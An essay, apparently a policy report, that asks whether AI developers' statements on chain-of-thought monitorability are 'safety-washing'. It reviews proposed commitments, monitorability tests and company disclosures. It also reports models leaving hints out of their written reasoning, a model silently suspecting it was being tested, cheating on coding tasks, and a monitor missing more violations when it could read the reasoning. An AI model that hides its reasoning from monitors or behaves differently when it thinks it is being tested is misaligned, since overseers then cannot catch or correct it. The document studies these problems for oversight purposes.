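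Researchers could usefully apply the same method to monitorability scores. But the dispute over developers' statements involves the broader sense of safety-washing, which concerns a company's reputation and conduct. Critics fear that developers will make models more capable in ways that leave their reasoning harder to read, while publicly reassuring everyone that the problem is under control. The dispute is not about whether developers have passed off capability as monitorability.

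### A working definition

Scholars of greenwashing don't agree on a definition either. Koch and Denner (2025) collected 646 definitions from 332 journal articles. Some form of deceptiveness appeared in 72.4% of them and a gap between claims and practice in 38.9%, but only 11.1% mentioned intent. Koch and Denner themselves define greenwashing as an organization portraying itself as greener than it is by communicating "false, vague, irrelevant, or selective information".

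For AI, safety-washing can be defined as gaining a reputation for safety from words or work that do not make the product or conduct correspondingly safer. The word "correspondingly" is needed because washing can do some good. Scholl guesses that hotel towel signs are mildly good for the environment, and some of the people who put them up surely care about it. Similarly, a statement that makes a developer slightly more careful can still be safety-washing if it earns the developer a reputation for great care. Safety-washing is therefore a matter of degree, and people will disagree about how much credit a given statement deserves.

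The definition leaves out Koch and Denner's list of causes. Nearly every statement on monitorability is vague somewhere, so if the definition included vagueness, most of them would count as safety-washing before anyone had looked at what the developers did. The list is more useful as a guide to where a misleading impression might come from.

Sociologists who study organizations use a related idea, decoupling, in which a formal policy leaves practice unchanged. This would describe a developer that had a policy of weighing monitorability scores but whose engineers never saw them. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* argues that a different kind of decoupling has become more common and more consequential. An organization does what its policy requires, but this contributes little to the policy's purpose, and resources often go into monitoring and evaluation at the expense of the organization's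 main goals. A developer could publish monitorability scores with every model, as promised, while its models' reasoning became less informative each year. An auditor who checked only whether the developer had kept its promise would find nothing wrong. The working definition covers this case too, since it depends on whether anything became safer.

### Three hard cases

A developer that publishes a bad monitorability score and releases the model anyway may be acting recklessly, but it is not safety-washing, because it has given the public a reason to think less of its safety and the evidence to object. It is safety-washing if the developer puts the score deep in a long system card while its launch announcement calls the model the company's safest yet, because that is the kind of selective information Koch and Denner describe.

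A developer that claims to have "considered" monitorability but documents nothing is harder to judge. Its engineers may have given up an efficient design after weeks of argument, or someone may have raised the subject briefly in a meeting. Outsiders who can't tell which happened can't show that the claim is safety-washing, but they have no reason to give the developer credit for it either. Writing a short record would take little effort, so suspicion becomes reasonable if the developer keeps advertising its deliberations without ever describing one. If it never mentions them in public, they don't improve its reputation and the charge doesn't apply.

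A developer might also make a promise that is easy to keep, such as a promise to report a score that it expects to be flattering. *Beware safety-washing* counts choosing a convenient approach to safety among the tactics, and readable reasoning was convenient while models had no other way to solve hard problems. But an easy promise can become hard to keep. If the score collapses, the developer has to publish the bad result or visibly break its word. The towel sign was easy for the hotel too, but it was greenwashing because the hotel was expanding. An easy promise is innocent unless the developer presents it as a sacrifice or uses it to distract people from something worse.

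### Broken promises, cautious wording and careless readers

Breaking a promise is not necessarily safety-washing. In early 2026 Anthropic loosened its pledge to pause development when its safeguards were inadequate. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that the revised policy promises delay only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anyone who had relied on the old pledge has a grievance, but Anthropic published the change, so people could stop giving it credit for that pledge. To show that the old pledge was safety-washing, a critic would have to argue that it made little difference while it was in force, or that Anthropic continued to benefit from it afterwards.

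Vague wording can also be honest. When Korbak and colleagues declined to set a minimum score, they could point out that nobody knew what score would be enough. Organizations also sometimes promise less than they do. *Decoupling in a Different Way* (Desai, 2026) studied community policing in a nationwide panel of American law enforcement agencies. Agencies that used the practices more often were more likely to have formal policies on them, but this relationship was weaker where competing pressures made flexibility valuable. Desai attributes this to organizations avoiding formal policies to keep expectations low and stay free to change course. A developer could likewise protect its models' reasoning carefully and promise very little. That would be the opposite of washing, but it would give people who need the practice to continue little assurance that it will.

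Readers can also take a true statement to mean more than it does. In a Hacker News discussion of the position paper, started by the user mfiguiere, one commenter described researchers at competing companies as "jointly committing" to restraint. The researchers had committed to nothing, and given the paper's disclaimer, it would be unfair to blame them for the misreading. Lyon and Montgomery's definition of greenwashing, which the Erb Institute quotes, covers "any communication that misleads people" into overly positive beliefs. Read literally, that includes innocent statements that people misunderstand. A better test is how the company acts once it notices that people have mistaken a recommendation for a commitment. If it repeats or exploits the flattering version, it becomes responsible for the misunderstanding.

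### With or without intent

The strong version of the safety-washing charge is that the developer means to mislead, and the weak version is that the statement misleads whatever anyone intended. The weak version has good precedents: the *CSSN Working Paper 2021 on Assessing Greenwashing* (2021) counts communications as greenwashing if they create a false positive impression "intentionally or not", and Ren and colleagues use the same phrase about presenting capability gains as safety advances.

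To prove the strong charge, a critic needs evidence of what people knew. Internal messages showing that executives had already chosen an unreadable design when they promised to protect readable reasoning would be strong evidence. Hedged wording is poor evidence, because sincere and cynical authors both have reasons to hedge. The critic also needs to specify whose intent is at issue. If a researcher writes a recommendation in good faith and an executive or press office later uses it to deflect criticism, the company may be guilty of safety-washing even though the researcher is not.

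A critic can make the weak charge without evidence about motives. Showing that a statement reassured people without changing anything identifies a real problem, because people misled by accident are no safer than if they had been misled deliberately. But it doesn't establish anyone's motives, so the critic can't conclude from it that anyone lied.

### Who has made the charge

Web and news searches found nobody who calls the position paper safety-washing, though someone may have done so on a forum or social media. The critics they did find attacked other things, mainly OpenAI's conduct over GPT-6 Astra.

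Galetti, a philosopher at the University of Johannesburg, came closest in a column for Business Day. Galetti describes Astra's looped architecture as a possible loophole that protects investors' profits: "If one does not know, one does not have to disclose". This is a serious accusation about motive, and Galetti admits that it involves speculation, but it concerns the model's design. Galetti treats the 2025 paper as a sincere warning in gentle language and a sign that its authors feared what has since happened.

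Others have used the paper in much the same way. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that people on both sides of the argument over Astra had helped write the paper. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* opens with a joke about building the thing a cautionary tale warned against, but the essay is about recurrence and its risks and isn't aimed at the paper.

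Some commentators do accuse AI companies of using safety talk for their own ends, but not over statements about chain-of-thought monitorability. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, called the proposals in Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's essay on slowing AI development "relatively toothless". Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) reports that, according to experts and former government evaluators, the companies appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight. They were discussing the companies' warnings and calls for regulation, which don't fit neatly with Metzinger's idea of ethics washing because he had in mind companies that wanted to prevent regulation.

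A more closely related criticism concerns the voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026. According to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, the law professor Kimberlee Weatherall objected that the accord lets companies define safety for themselves and specifies no consequences for a breach. Weatherall did not extend this criticism to monitorability statements, but one could say much the same of several of them.

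### The argument, and what would test it

Since no prominent critic seems to have set out the case against the monitorability statements in full, it has to be reconstructed from these neighbouring complaints:

1. The wording permits every decision a developer might want to take.
2. Nobody can make it costly for the developer to depart from the statement.
3. The statement earns the developer credit for caring about safety.
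4. The developer behaves as it would have behaved without the statement.

Therefore, the statement serves as cover.

The argument depends mostly on its last two premises, because a statement that earns credit and changes nothing already comes close to meeting the working definition. The first two premises are mainly reasons to expect that the statement will change nothing. They don't prove it, because people sometimes follow a vague and unenforceable norm when their colleagues expect them to. The argument also needs an unstated premise that the developer has conduct to hide. If a developer would have kept its models' reasoning readable anyway, its statement may be unnecessary, but it doesn't hide anything.

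One premise of the safety-washing charge is that a statement's wording permits everything. A critic can test this by reading the text, and the premise fails if the statement rules out at least one decision a developer might realistically want to make. OpenAI's early-2026 commitment not to put direct optimization pressure on chains of thought rules one out, though the premise looks much stronger against a recommendation to "consider" something. Firm language can also permit a great deal. TechRadar's *Why is there so much worry about OpenAI Astra* quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as promising at Astra's launch that the company would not accept a loss of monitoring ability "beyond a certain level" and would "withhold scaling" until it had regained enough confidence. Pachocki did not give the level. The promise would forbid something definite if OpenAI named the level before testing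 its next model, but the critic would have a strong case if OpenAI named it afterwards and set it just below the model's score.

**Can anyone penalize a developer for departing from its statement?** This matters most for the firmer statements, because a developer can hardly depart from one that permits everything. Fines and lawsuits are the obvious penalties, but a lost contract or the resignation of important researchers would count too. The best evidence for the premise would be a clear breach that outsiders knew about but that brought the developer no penalty. A breach that outsiders couldn't detect would also support it, because they would have no chance to respond. Evidence against it would be a developer that suffered a noticeable penalty for breaking its word, or delayed a profitable release to avoid one.

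**Does the statement earn credit?** A developer may want to impress customers, legislators, investors or the researchers it hopes to hire, and these groups will react differently. A critic could look for companies that cite their monitorability statements when they lobby or raise money, and for news reports that repeat a "commitment" without its conditions. The summary of Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, presents experts' worries alongside Pachocki's assurance that OpenAI is committed to keeping its models' reasoning interpretable. Readers who are satisfied by that assurance have given OpenAI credit. But statements can also embarrass the people who made them. Constantin reminds readers that OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote the paper recommending that developers report on the matter now in dispute. If such reminders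 lose the company more goodwill than the paper earned, the company gets no net credit, and critics have a modest way to discourage developers from going back on their statements.

**Would the developer have behaved the same way anyway?** This premise is the hardest to establish because nobody can observe how the same company would have behaved without its statement. Comparing developers whose employees signed the position paper with developers that had no signatories, such as xAI, would not show that the paper changed anyone's conduct, because the signatories' companies may have cared more about monitorability to begin with. A decision in which preserving monitorability would cost the developer money would be better evidence. If the developer abandoned a cheaper architecture, and its records showed employees citing the public statement as a reason, the premise would be false in that instance.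 If it adopted every profitable change, including some that made the reasoning harder to read, and mentioned monitorability only in its announcements, the premise would look true. Until profit and monitorability conflict, good behaviour reveals little about whether the statement had any effect.

A statement that eventually fails may still have had an effect before then. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper by Korbak and colleagues, one commenter argued that it is good to defend lines "even if they get blown past", unless doing so gets in the way of a better strategy, and compared this to a fighting retreat. A statement might, for example, lead a developer to adopt an unreadable design two years later than it otherwise would have, and researchers might use those two years to improve other ways of monitoring models. The statement would then have affected the developer's conduct, even though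 anyone looking only at the final decision would conclude that it had been ignored.

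## Whether the hedged wording is evasion or caution

The safety-washing charge begins with the premise that a statement's wording permits any decision. This is nearly true of Korbak and colleagues' advice that developers "should consider" monitorability when they train and deploy models, since a developer can consider a terrible score and go ahead anyway.

The authors wrote as individuals and couldn't bind their employers, which explains why the paper contains no promises. A critic can reply that this doesn't explain why the advice is so mild. A doctor can't force a patient to quit smoking either, but will still say "stop smoking" rather than "consider the impact of smoking on your lungs".

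Mild advice from respected experts may also lower the standard for everyone else. A company that considers monitorability and then ignores it can say it did what 41 researchers recommended. Six months later, the Frontier Model Forum asked the industry to make monitorability "a key metric in development and deployment decisions", but a company could do that and still give revenue more weight. Outside critics of developers' safety policies want much stricter language. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that OpenAI make the thresholds in its safety framework "measurable, risk-tiered, and externally enforceable".

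### Why the authors hedged

In July 2025 there was no agreed measure of monitorability. According to Korbak and colleagues, the existing tests mostly used simple question answering and couldn't distinguish reasoning that a model has to write down from reasoning that it merely tends to write down. A developer that promised a minimum score would have had to invent the test as well. More than a year later, Davies and Bearman (2026) wrote in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that developers still had no standard methods, which makes it hard to compare models from different companies.

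This is a good reason not to name a minimum score. But the authors faced the same difficulty when they asked developers to publish results, and they handled it by asking developers to start once credible tests exist. They could have asked developers to set a minimum score on the same condition. The lack of a measure also matters little for decisions about architecture. A developer knows before training whether a new design will do much of its reasoning in internal states, yet the authors wrote only that developers "might consider whether to proceed" with such a design.

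Their next reason concerns process supervision, which means directly rewarding the steps of a model's reasoning. It might make models behave better and help people supervise work whose results are hard to check, and the authors didn't want to rule it out before anyone understood how much it would reduce monitorability.

Expert opinion on training models' reasoning directly had already shifted once. In online discussion after the paper's announcement, one commenter recalled that a few years earlier safety researchers had generally preferred process supervision, because it would teach models to act for reasons that people endorse. By 2025 many of them were warning developers not to train the reasoning directly. The commenter suggested that rewarding results had worked better and had not yet produced the opaque reasoning that some people feared. Bowen Baker, one of the position paper's senior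 authors, had co-written *Let's Verify Step by Step*, OpenAI's 2023 paper on process supervision, with John Schulman and Ilya Sutskever, who both endorsed the position paper.

Rohin Shah, another senior author, disputed this history. He remembered many people at OpenAI who had favoured rewarding results because it kept pressure off the chain of thought. At Google DeepMind, he remembered perhaps five to ten people, out of thousands, who had favoured process supervision for safety reasons. He was still keen on it. Another participant agreed with his recollection and thought the older view had never had as much agreement as the new paper.

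If Shah is right, experts had disagreed all along and one side had gained support. Either way, a permanent ban on process supervision would have been rash in 2025. But this uncertainty is a better reason for a rule with a review date than for a rule that forbids nothing. The commenter who described the reversal similarly suggested that commitments should include a legitimate way to amend them, and conceded that this would make them less forceful.

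The same commenter also defended the wording more cynically, arguing that developers tend to cross safety lines when doing so makes their models more capable and poses no immediate danger. A rule against training on the chain of thought therefore probably wouldn't last, and the authors were wise not to rely heavily on one. That may be a fair prediction, but it supports much of the critics' case. If developers would abandon a firm rule as soon as it held back their models, a request to "consider" something will hardly restrain them. A firm rule would at least let outsiders say when a developer had broken it.

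Finally, the authors warn that firm commitments might rule out better safety methods, but this warning applies only to research strategies that "unconditionally preserve" monitorability in its current forms. A promise with an exception for demonstrably better methods would avoid the problem. Davies and Bearman leave room for improvement in another way. They specify what developers should report but not which test to use, so that developers can adopt better tests and the results are harder to game.

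Some of the softness probably comes from compromise among the authors. Shah said in the discussion that they would disagree among themselves about the exact claims if pressed on the details. Getting 41 people from competing companies, universities and a government institute to agree on a text usually means removing whatever any of them strongly objects to. The paper may therefore be milder than many of its authors' own views, for a reason that is neither scientific caution nor an attempt to mislead the public.

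### Whether chains of thought deserve the trust

Some researchers also object on scientific grounds to relying on chains of thought at all. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that the reasoning a model writes down can mislead people and is "neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability". Their paper appeared in the same month as the position paper, and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal is an author of both. The two positions are consistent, because someone can consider a source of information unreliable and still want to keep it.

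Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports several results that bear on this objection. In April 2025 Anthropic gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. These figures may understate how faithful the models' explanations are. In July 2026 Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed that a hint can influence the written steps even if the model never mentions it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that didn't mention the hint counted as faithful by other measures.

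A result from the UK AI Security Institute is more worrying. In a simulated security task, one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, checked records of another, GPT-6 Astra, for violations. It missed 19% of the records that contained one, and 51% when it could also read the full chain of thought. Exame notes that OpenAI's system card doesn't give the number of records or explain why detection got worse, so this is weak evidence about monitoring in general. The institute pointed out that models from the same family may share blind spots. Still, the other model's explanations may have persuaded the monitor that nothing was wrong. In OpenAI's own tests in 2025, reading the chain of thought had almost always helped.

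A developer could use the objection by Barez and colleagues to argue for weaker commitments, on the grounds that there is little reason to give up a cheaper design to preserve chains of thought if they are a poor guide to what models are doing. This argument has some force against a promise to keep the text readable for its own sake, but much less against a promise to keep it useful to monitors, because a test can show whether it is useful.

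Barez and colleagues' objection is a better argument for stronger warnings, and for rules limiting how far developers may rely on chains of thought, than for weaker commitments. For example, a developer might promise never to treat a clean chain of thought as sufficient evidence that a model is safe. Korbak and colleagues warn against relying on such evidence alone in their section on limitations, but none of their three recommendations to developers includes a rule against it.

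### Rules about results and rules about design

By 2026 some people were proposing rules specific enough that a developer could break them. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had signed the position paper, suggested that developers agree to use a model internally only if their monitoring would still catch it attempting sophisticated sabotage. The monitoring could include any method the developer uses in practice, such as techniques for reading the model's internal states.

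Hubinger's rule would protect the ability to catch a dangerous model rather than the chain of thought itself. That ability is the main reason for wanting a readable chain of thought. The rule addresses two of the worries behind the 2025 wording. If process supervision makes models easier to monitor, the test results should show it and the developer can go ahead with it. If another method replaces reading chains of thought, the developer can rely on that. A developer that failed the test could improve its monitoring or undo whatever had made the model harder to monitor. Hubinger did not expect a full ban at first, and thought developers might begin with a joint statement or a transparency measure.

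One participant argued that developers' published risk assessments already depend on the claim that their models cannot carry out sophisticated sabotage unnoticed. Another replied that recent incidents had shown developers failing to monitor their models adequately, and wondered how anyone could still accept that claim. If the reply is right, such a rule might have consequences sooner than its supporters expect.

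One respondent tentatively favoured the proposal but also wanted a rule on architecture, under which developers would agree not to train models that reason in internal states. The respondent's main argument was that testing a finished model comes too late, because by then many people have worked hard on it and the company has several reasons to use it. They will argue about whether the test was fair and whether some improvement to the monitoring is good enough, and the respondent expected the decision always to lean towards deployment. Retraining with an older design would be so expensive that the company would probably settle for a partial repair.

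The respondent also pointed out that a test covers only the kinds of misbehaviour its designers thought of. People who read chains of thought sometimes notice things nobody was looking for, and a developer could lose this benefit without any change in its test score.

A participant countered that clear evidence of harm would make it easier to get an unreadable design removed from the next model. The respondent doubted that the evidence would arrive in time. A new design might make little difference at first but allow unwritten reasoning to improve faster with each generation. The trend could take several generations to notice, and by then the developer might depend on the design.

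It is hard to say which side is right. A rule on architecture could forbid a harmless design. For example, the small looped models that researchers have tested were not systematically harder to monitor than ordinary ones. But if the rule depends on test results, pressure on the testers could let a harmful design through. The respondent's preference for both rules seems sensible, since restricting designs early would leave testers with fewer difficult decisions.

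### Measuring how much a model can do without writing

A rule on architecture has to define which architectures it covers. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* offers one possible definition, developing an idea from Google DeepMind. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of calculations, each depending on the one before, that an AI system can carry out without passing through readable text. Writing a longer chain of thought doesn't increase it, because each written token brings the calculation back to readable text.

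Redwood counts in very small steps, each of which combines two numbers into one. Adding up 4,096 numbers takes 12 successive steps, because each round of pairing halves how many are left and 2¹² = 4,096. This is why the approximate formula for an ordinary transformer contains logarithms:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token, n is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose a model has 60 layers, with d = 4,096 and n = 65,536. Each layer contributes (4 × 12) + 16 + 17 = 81 steps, so the depth is 60 × 81 = 4,860. Different changes affect this figure very differently:

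- Doubling the length of the text adds one step per layer and raises the depth to 4,920.
- Running the whole stack of layers four times before writing each token raises it to 19,440.
- Replacing the written reasoning with 1,000 steps of latent reasoning raises it to 4,860,000.

According to Redwood, no open-source model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, so four loops would give this fairly modest model a greater depth than any of them.

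A developer can calculate the depth before training a model, which avoids a dispute over a finished one. But the measure is only a proxy. Redwood counts a token as readable if the model originally learned its meaning from human material, even if later training has turned the chain of thought into gibberish. Directly rewarding the reasoning usually leaves the depth unchanged too. A limit on depth would therefore address the danger from new architectures but do very little about the other dangers. Redwood also admits that its method overestimates the depth of one existing model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which performs long sequences of trivial calculations.

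In its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), Redwood Research does not propose a limit but mainly asks developers to publish the approximate depth of their models and have outsiders verify it. The outsiders wouldn't necessarily need to see the designs, since interviews with employees and a whistleblower channel might be enough. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes that never leave the company. The position paper had suggested documenting decisions about new architectures only for deployed models.

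Redwood also wants developers to share evidence about monitorability, with outside experts reviewing it roughly every six months, and to publish a policy on architectures that allow more latent reasoning. The policy would explain which designs cause concern, what evidence would show such a design is acceptable, and how the developer trades performance against monitorability. A developer could do all of this and still build a model with enormous depth. Davies and Bearman acknowledge the same limitation in their disclosure proposal, which would constrain "only what [developers] report". But a missing report would be obvious, and a false one would give a whistleblower a specific claim to contradict.

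In *The case for reasoning transparency*, an essay published by Google DeepMind's DeepMind Institute, Shah and Anca Dragan, who both signed the position paper, argue for preserving readable reasoning. The line introducing the essay ends, "We must strive to keep that window open." This is more urgent than "consider", but it is still only an aim, and would be a weaker commitment than either Hubinger's rule or Redwood's reports.

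Two Redwood researchers, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, also signed the position paper. So some of the firmer language of 2026 came from people who had signed the softer language of 2025, or from their colleagues. Hubinger, for example, proposed a rule that would restrict his own employer, which would be odd if he had supported the earlier wording to protect it. This makes caution a more plausible explanation than evasion in the authors' case. His proposal is much weaker evidence about the companies, because an employee's proposal places no burden on the employer until the employer adopts it.

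### A version that a developer could break

The paper's recommendation on training and deployment could become a commitment along the following lines. The numbers are only for illustration.

> We will not deploy a new model internally or release it unless monitors reading its chain of thought catch at least 85% of the violations in a test we published before training began, while wrongly flagging no more than 1% of harmless runs. An outside assessor will confirm the result. We may change this rule only for models we have not begun to train, and only after publishing our reasons.

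Each addition takes away something that a developer would rather keep:

| Words added | What they would cost the developer |
|---|---|
| "will not", in place of "should consider" | The option of going ahead after a bad result; in the worst case, everything it spent on training the model |
| "inside the company" | Its own staff's use of its best model, and not only sales |
| "reading its chain of thought" | The freedom to adopt a design or a monitor that doesn't need readable text, even one that works just as well |
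| "at least 85%" | The chance to see the score before deciding what score is acceptable |
| "no more than 1% of harmless runs" | The easiest way to pass, which is to flag everything |
| "published before training began" | The choice of a flattering test, but also the chance to correct a faulty one |
| "An outside assessor" | Some secrecy, and probably some delay |
| "only for models that we have not yet begun to train" | An exemption for the model it has just finished, which is the one it will want most |

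If the developer deleted the words "reading its chain of thought", it would have something close to Hubinger's rule. It could then use whatever monitoring works best, but it would no longer be committed to keeping its models' reasoning readable.

A precise threshold also means that good monitors could fail a test by bad luck. Suppose a long-run catch rate of 87% of violations is good enough, and the monitors achieve it. On a test with 200 violations, they would still fall below 85% about one time in six. With 2,000 violations, this would happen less than one time in 200, but someone would have to write and check the extra cases. The 1% limit on false alarms might also exclude a good system, since false alarms matter little where the developer can easily get another answer.

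The test itself may also be wrong. OpenAI traced an apparent fall in monitorability to its own scoring method, and under a commitment like this one, it might have had to abandon a sound model because of that flaw. This is the best argument for the authors' caution about fixed thresholds, and it was stronger in 2025, when the tests were newer.

Passing the test could be expensive even if nothing goes wrong. Inc. Russia reports that an OpenAI study of its models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra linked their less transparent reasoning partly to efforts to save computing power. If a company handles millions of requests, switching to a smaller model that reasons at greater length would make each one slower and more expensive. Saying "will not" could therefore cost a developer money every day, whereas it has to "consider" the matter only once.

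The authors had good reasons in 2025 to leave out the 85%, the choice of test and any unconditional protection for chains of thought in their present form, but no comparable reason to be so tentative about record-keeping. They could have asked developers to record why they were adopting a less readable design, for internal models as well as public ones, and to let an outsider check the record. These requests didn't require an agreed measure of monitorability and wouldn't have prevented anyone from using a better safety method.

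## What developers have done: reporting, training rewards and monitoring

The last premise of the safety-washing charge is that developers behave as they would have without their statements. They have had more than a year to prove this wrong. They have done best at publishing monitorability results, less well at keeping their models' reasoning away from training rewards, and worst at running monitors where they most needed them. Some of this conduct began before the July 2025 position paper, so even good behaviour isn't necessarily evidence that the paper changed anything.

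### From a research project to a routine test

OpenAI's 13 monitorability evaluations come from a research paper of December 2025 called *Monitoring Monitorability*. OpenAI used three designs:

- An intervention test checks whether the chain of thought reveals the influence of a hint or another change to the prompt.
- A process test uses a problem with only a few valid solutions, which human experts list in advance. The monitor has to work out which steps the model took.
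- An outcome-property test looks for something measurable in the result, such as cheating on a coding task, and checks whether the monitor can predict it.

OpenAI could compare its own models only with outside models that reveal their full chains of thought. It used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small DeepSeek model, so it had no figures for Anthropic's newest models or for any of Google's.

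According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI's March 2026 system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking was the first from any developer to report monitoring uplift with a standard model release. Monitoring uplift is how much better a monitor does when it can read the chain of thought than when it sees only the model's actions. OpenAI reported it again for GPT-5.6 in July and for GPT-6 Astra in September. It has therefore kept its promise to report, even though the results for Astra were bad.

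The same card gave a score for controllability. To measure it, OpenAI had built more than 13,000 tasks, each pairing a question from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as writing only in lowercase letters or adding a given word to every sentence. The 13 reasoning models it tested followed the instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Their reasoning often included a statement that it was breaking the instruction, but continued to break it. Larger models did somewhat better, while longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning lowered the scores. In one small open model, the score fell by more than a factor of ten during training. Telling a model that someone was monitoring it raised its score slightly.

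OpenAI called these scores reassuring but admitted that the tasks are only a proxy. A model that can't keep its reasoning in lowercase might still be able to leave a plan out of it, and OpenAI did not know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low. The scores were favorable to OpenAI when it promised to report controllability. Six months later, Astra scored substantially higher than its predecessors, so keeping the promise meant publishing a less favorable result.

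### An audit of three developers

In the autumn of 2026, Davies and Bearman checked how much Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclose. They scored 21 indicators that a developer could report from 1 to 5 on five qualities: how informative the indicator is, whether a method for measuring it exists, whether an outsider could verify it, how easily a developer could collect it, and how likely developers are to agree. They then chose an indicator for each of five conditions that CoT monitoring depends on, and looked for these indicators in the latest system cards and in research that the companies had published in the previous year.

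All three companies received the same marks:

| Indicator | What it would show | Mark for each company | What the companies disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside access to the CoT and details of the architecture | Whether the model still needs written reasoning | Partial | Developers in a pilot study gave the evaluation group METR raw chains of thought; Google DeepMind says it may grant such access, and Anthropic says it would generally seek to share architectural details that matter to a risk assessment |
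| Naturalness | Whether people can follow the reasoning | Partial | All three report on legibility, but they define it differently |
| Faithfulness | Whether the reasoning reflects the model's computation | Partial | Anthropic and OpenAI report different tests; Google DeepMind has treated the subject mainly in separate research |
| Detection | How much harmful behaviour gets past the monitor | Partial | All three report results, but from different test scenarios |
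| Uplift | How much reading the CoT helps the monitor | Full | All three compare monitors that can and cannot read the reasoning |

Full marks for uplift are an achievement, since no developer reported uplift with its releases before March 2026, but Anthropic's mark may be generous. Davies and Bearman ask for results across several threat scenarios, and they normally give a partial mark to a company that reports on a single domain or method. The comparison they credit to Anthropic comes from one evaluation, SHADE-Arena, in which a model tries to complete a secret harmful task alongside an ordinary one.

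"Partial" covers very different amounts of disclosure, so the table can't show which company discloses most. This breadth also weakens one of the audit's main claims. Davies and Bearman conclude that reporting all five indicators is feasible because at least one developer has reported every indicator, but for four of them, no developer has yet done so in full.

They acknowledge that their scoring relied partly on judgment. They defined only the scores of 1 and 5, and nobody outside the project scored the indicators, although about ten researchers commented on the leading candidates. They also favoured indicators that developers could easily collect and might agree to disclose. This makes the proposal practical, but a developer can score well without disclosing more sensitive information, such as how it trains its models. The audit also leaves out Meta, xAI and every Chinese developer. An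 earlier version, written for a July workshop, likewise found that no company covered the full set.

The companies are still hard to compare without standard methods, and other people can rarely repeat the results because most of the companies' tests are private.

### Bad news about the newest models

All three companies have published results that make their newest models look harder to monitor, which weakens the case for treating their reports as advertising. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind wrote that monitoring Gemini 4 Argon was "more challenging compared to past models". It also described the model's reasoning as legible, informative and free of spontaneous obfuscation, and found that Argon was no better than Gemini 3.1 Pro at controlling its reasoning after accounting for length.

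Anthropic has been blunter about its Mythos models, the most powerful it has released. In its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, it wrote that it had "little confidence" in any frontier model's tendency to explain its reasoning completely and accurately. It added that reading a model's reasoning is not, in general, a reliable way to tell whether the model is attempting something harmful. A company trying to take credit for its monitoring would have little reason to write this.

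Anthropic did defend the narrower claim that if information is missing from the written reasoning, the model probably isn't using it in a long sequence of steps. As evidence, it replaced Mythos Preview's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase and found that the model did just as well. If the model had hidden a code in its exact choice of words, it should have done worse. This supports the claim for mathematics, but Anthropic acknowledged that it hadn't tested every kind of task that matters for safety. Some harmful behaviour, such as subtly doing a task badly on purpose, may not need a long sequence of steps.

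Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic used interpretability tools on Mythos Preview during behavioural tests and found that in about 29% of transcripts the model suspected it was being tested but didn't write this down. A monitor that read only the chain of thought would have missed this, and anyone relying on that monitor might have taken good behaviour in a test as evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. In September, Anthropic reported that the later Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its reasoning than Mythos Preview, at least with the most effective prompt.

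These disclosures are good evidence that the companies don't use monitorability reports only to praise themselves. However, disclosing a problem doesn't commit anyone to fixing it.

### Whether the tests measure the right thing

The scores may also be a weaker measure of safety than they appear. Researchers who worked with the tests OpenAI released in April praised the project but argued in an online post that only its outcome-property tests measure how well a monitor detects misbehaviour. Intervention tests check whether a model mentions what influenced its answer, and process tests check whether it writes out its steps. A model could do both reliably and still not mention a plan to sabotage its work.

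The critics also had trouble getting usable results. They ran the hint tests on three fairly small DeepSeek models, using OpenAI's rule that a problem counts only if the hint clearly changes the model's answers. Of 500 mathematics problems, between 437 and 461 did not qualify in any of 100 random draws. Different problems also qualified for different models, so two models' scores on the same test can be based largely on different questions.

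They also found a flaw in one cheating test. OpenAI set coding tasks with limits that it believed no honest solution could meet, so it counted any solution that passed as cheating. One task allowed 96 characters where the reference solution had 1,317, but a DeepSeek model found a valid solution in 93. A monitor that correctly reported no cheating there would have lost marks. When the researchers counted only clear cases of cheating, the monitor's scores on the tests with length limits rose by about 17 percentage points. The flaw didn't benefit OpenAI, because it made the model look less monitorable than it was, but a flawed test is still a poor basis for deciding whether a model is safe to release.

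OpenAI had already acknowledged some related problems with its tests. They may be unrealistic, models may increasingly recognise them as tests, and models give monitors less misbehaviour to detect as they become better behaved. The objection applies less to SHADE-Arena and the similar LinuxArena, in which models attempt harmful tasks. Anthropic uses both for some of its results, and Google DeepMind also uses LinuxArena. The critics would prefer a collection of real incidents but doubt that companies would share one.

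### Whether the paper led to the reports

Much of the research behind the reports would probably have happened without the position paper. In March 2025, four months before the paper appeared, OpenAI proposed reading chains of thought to catch models that exploit flaws in their tasks. Five people who worked on that research, including Bowen Baker and Jakub Pachocki, later worked on *Monitoring Monitorability*. SHADE-Arena also appeared before the position paper, in June 2025.

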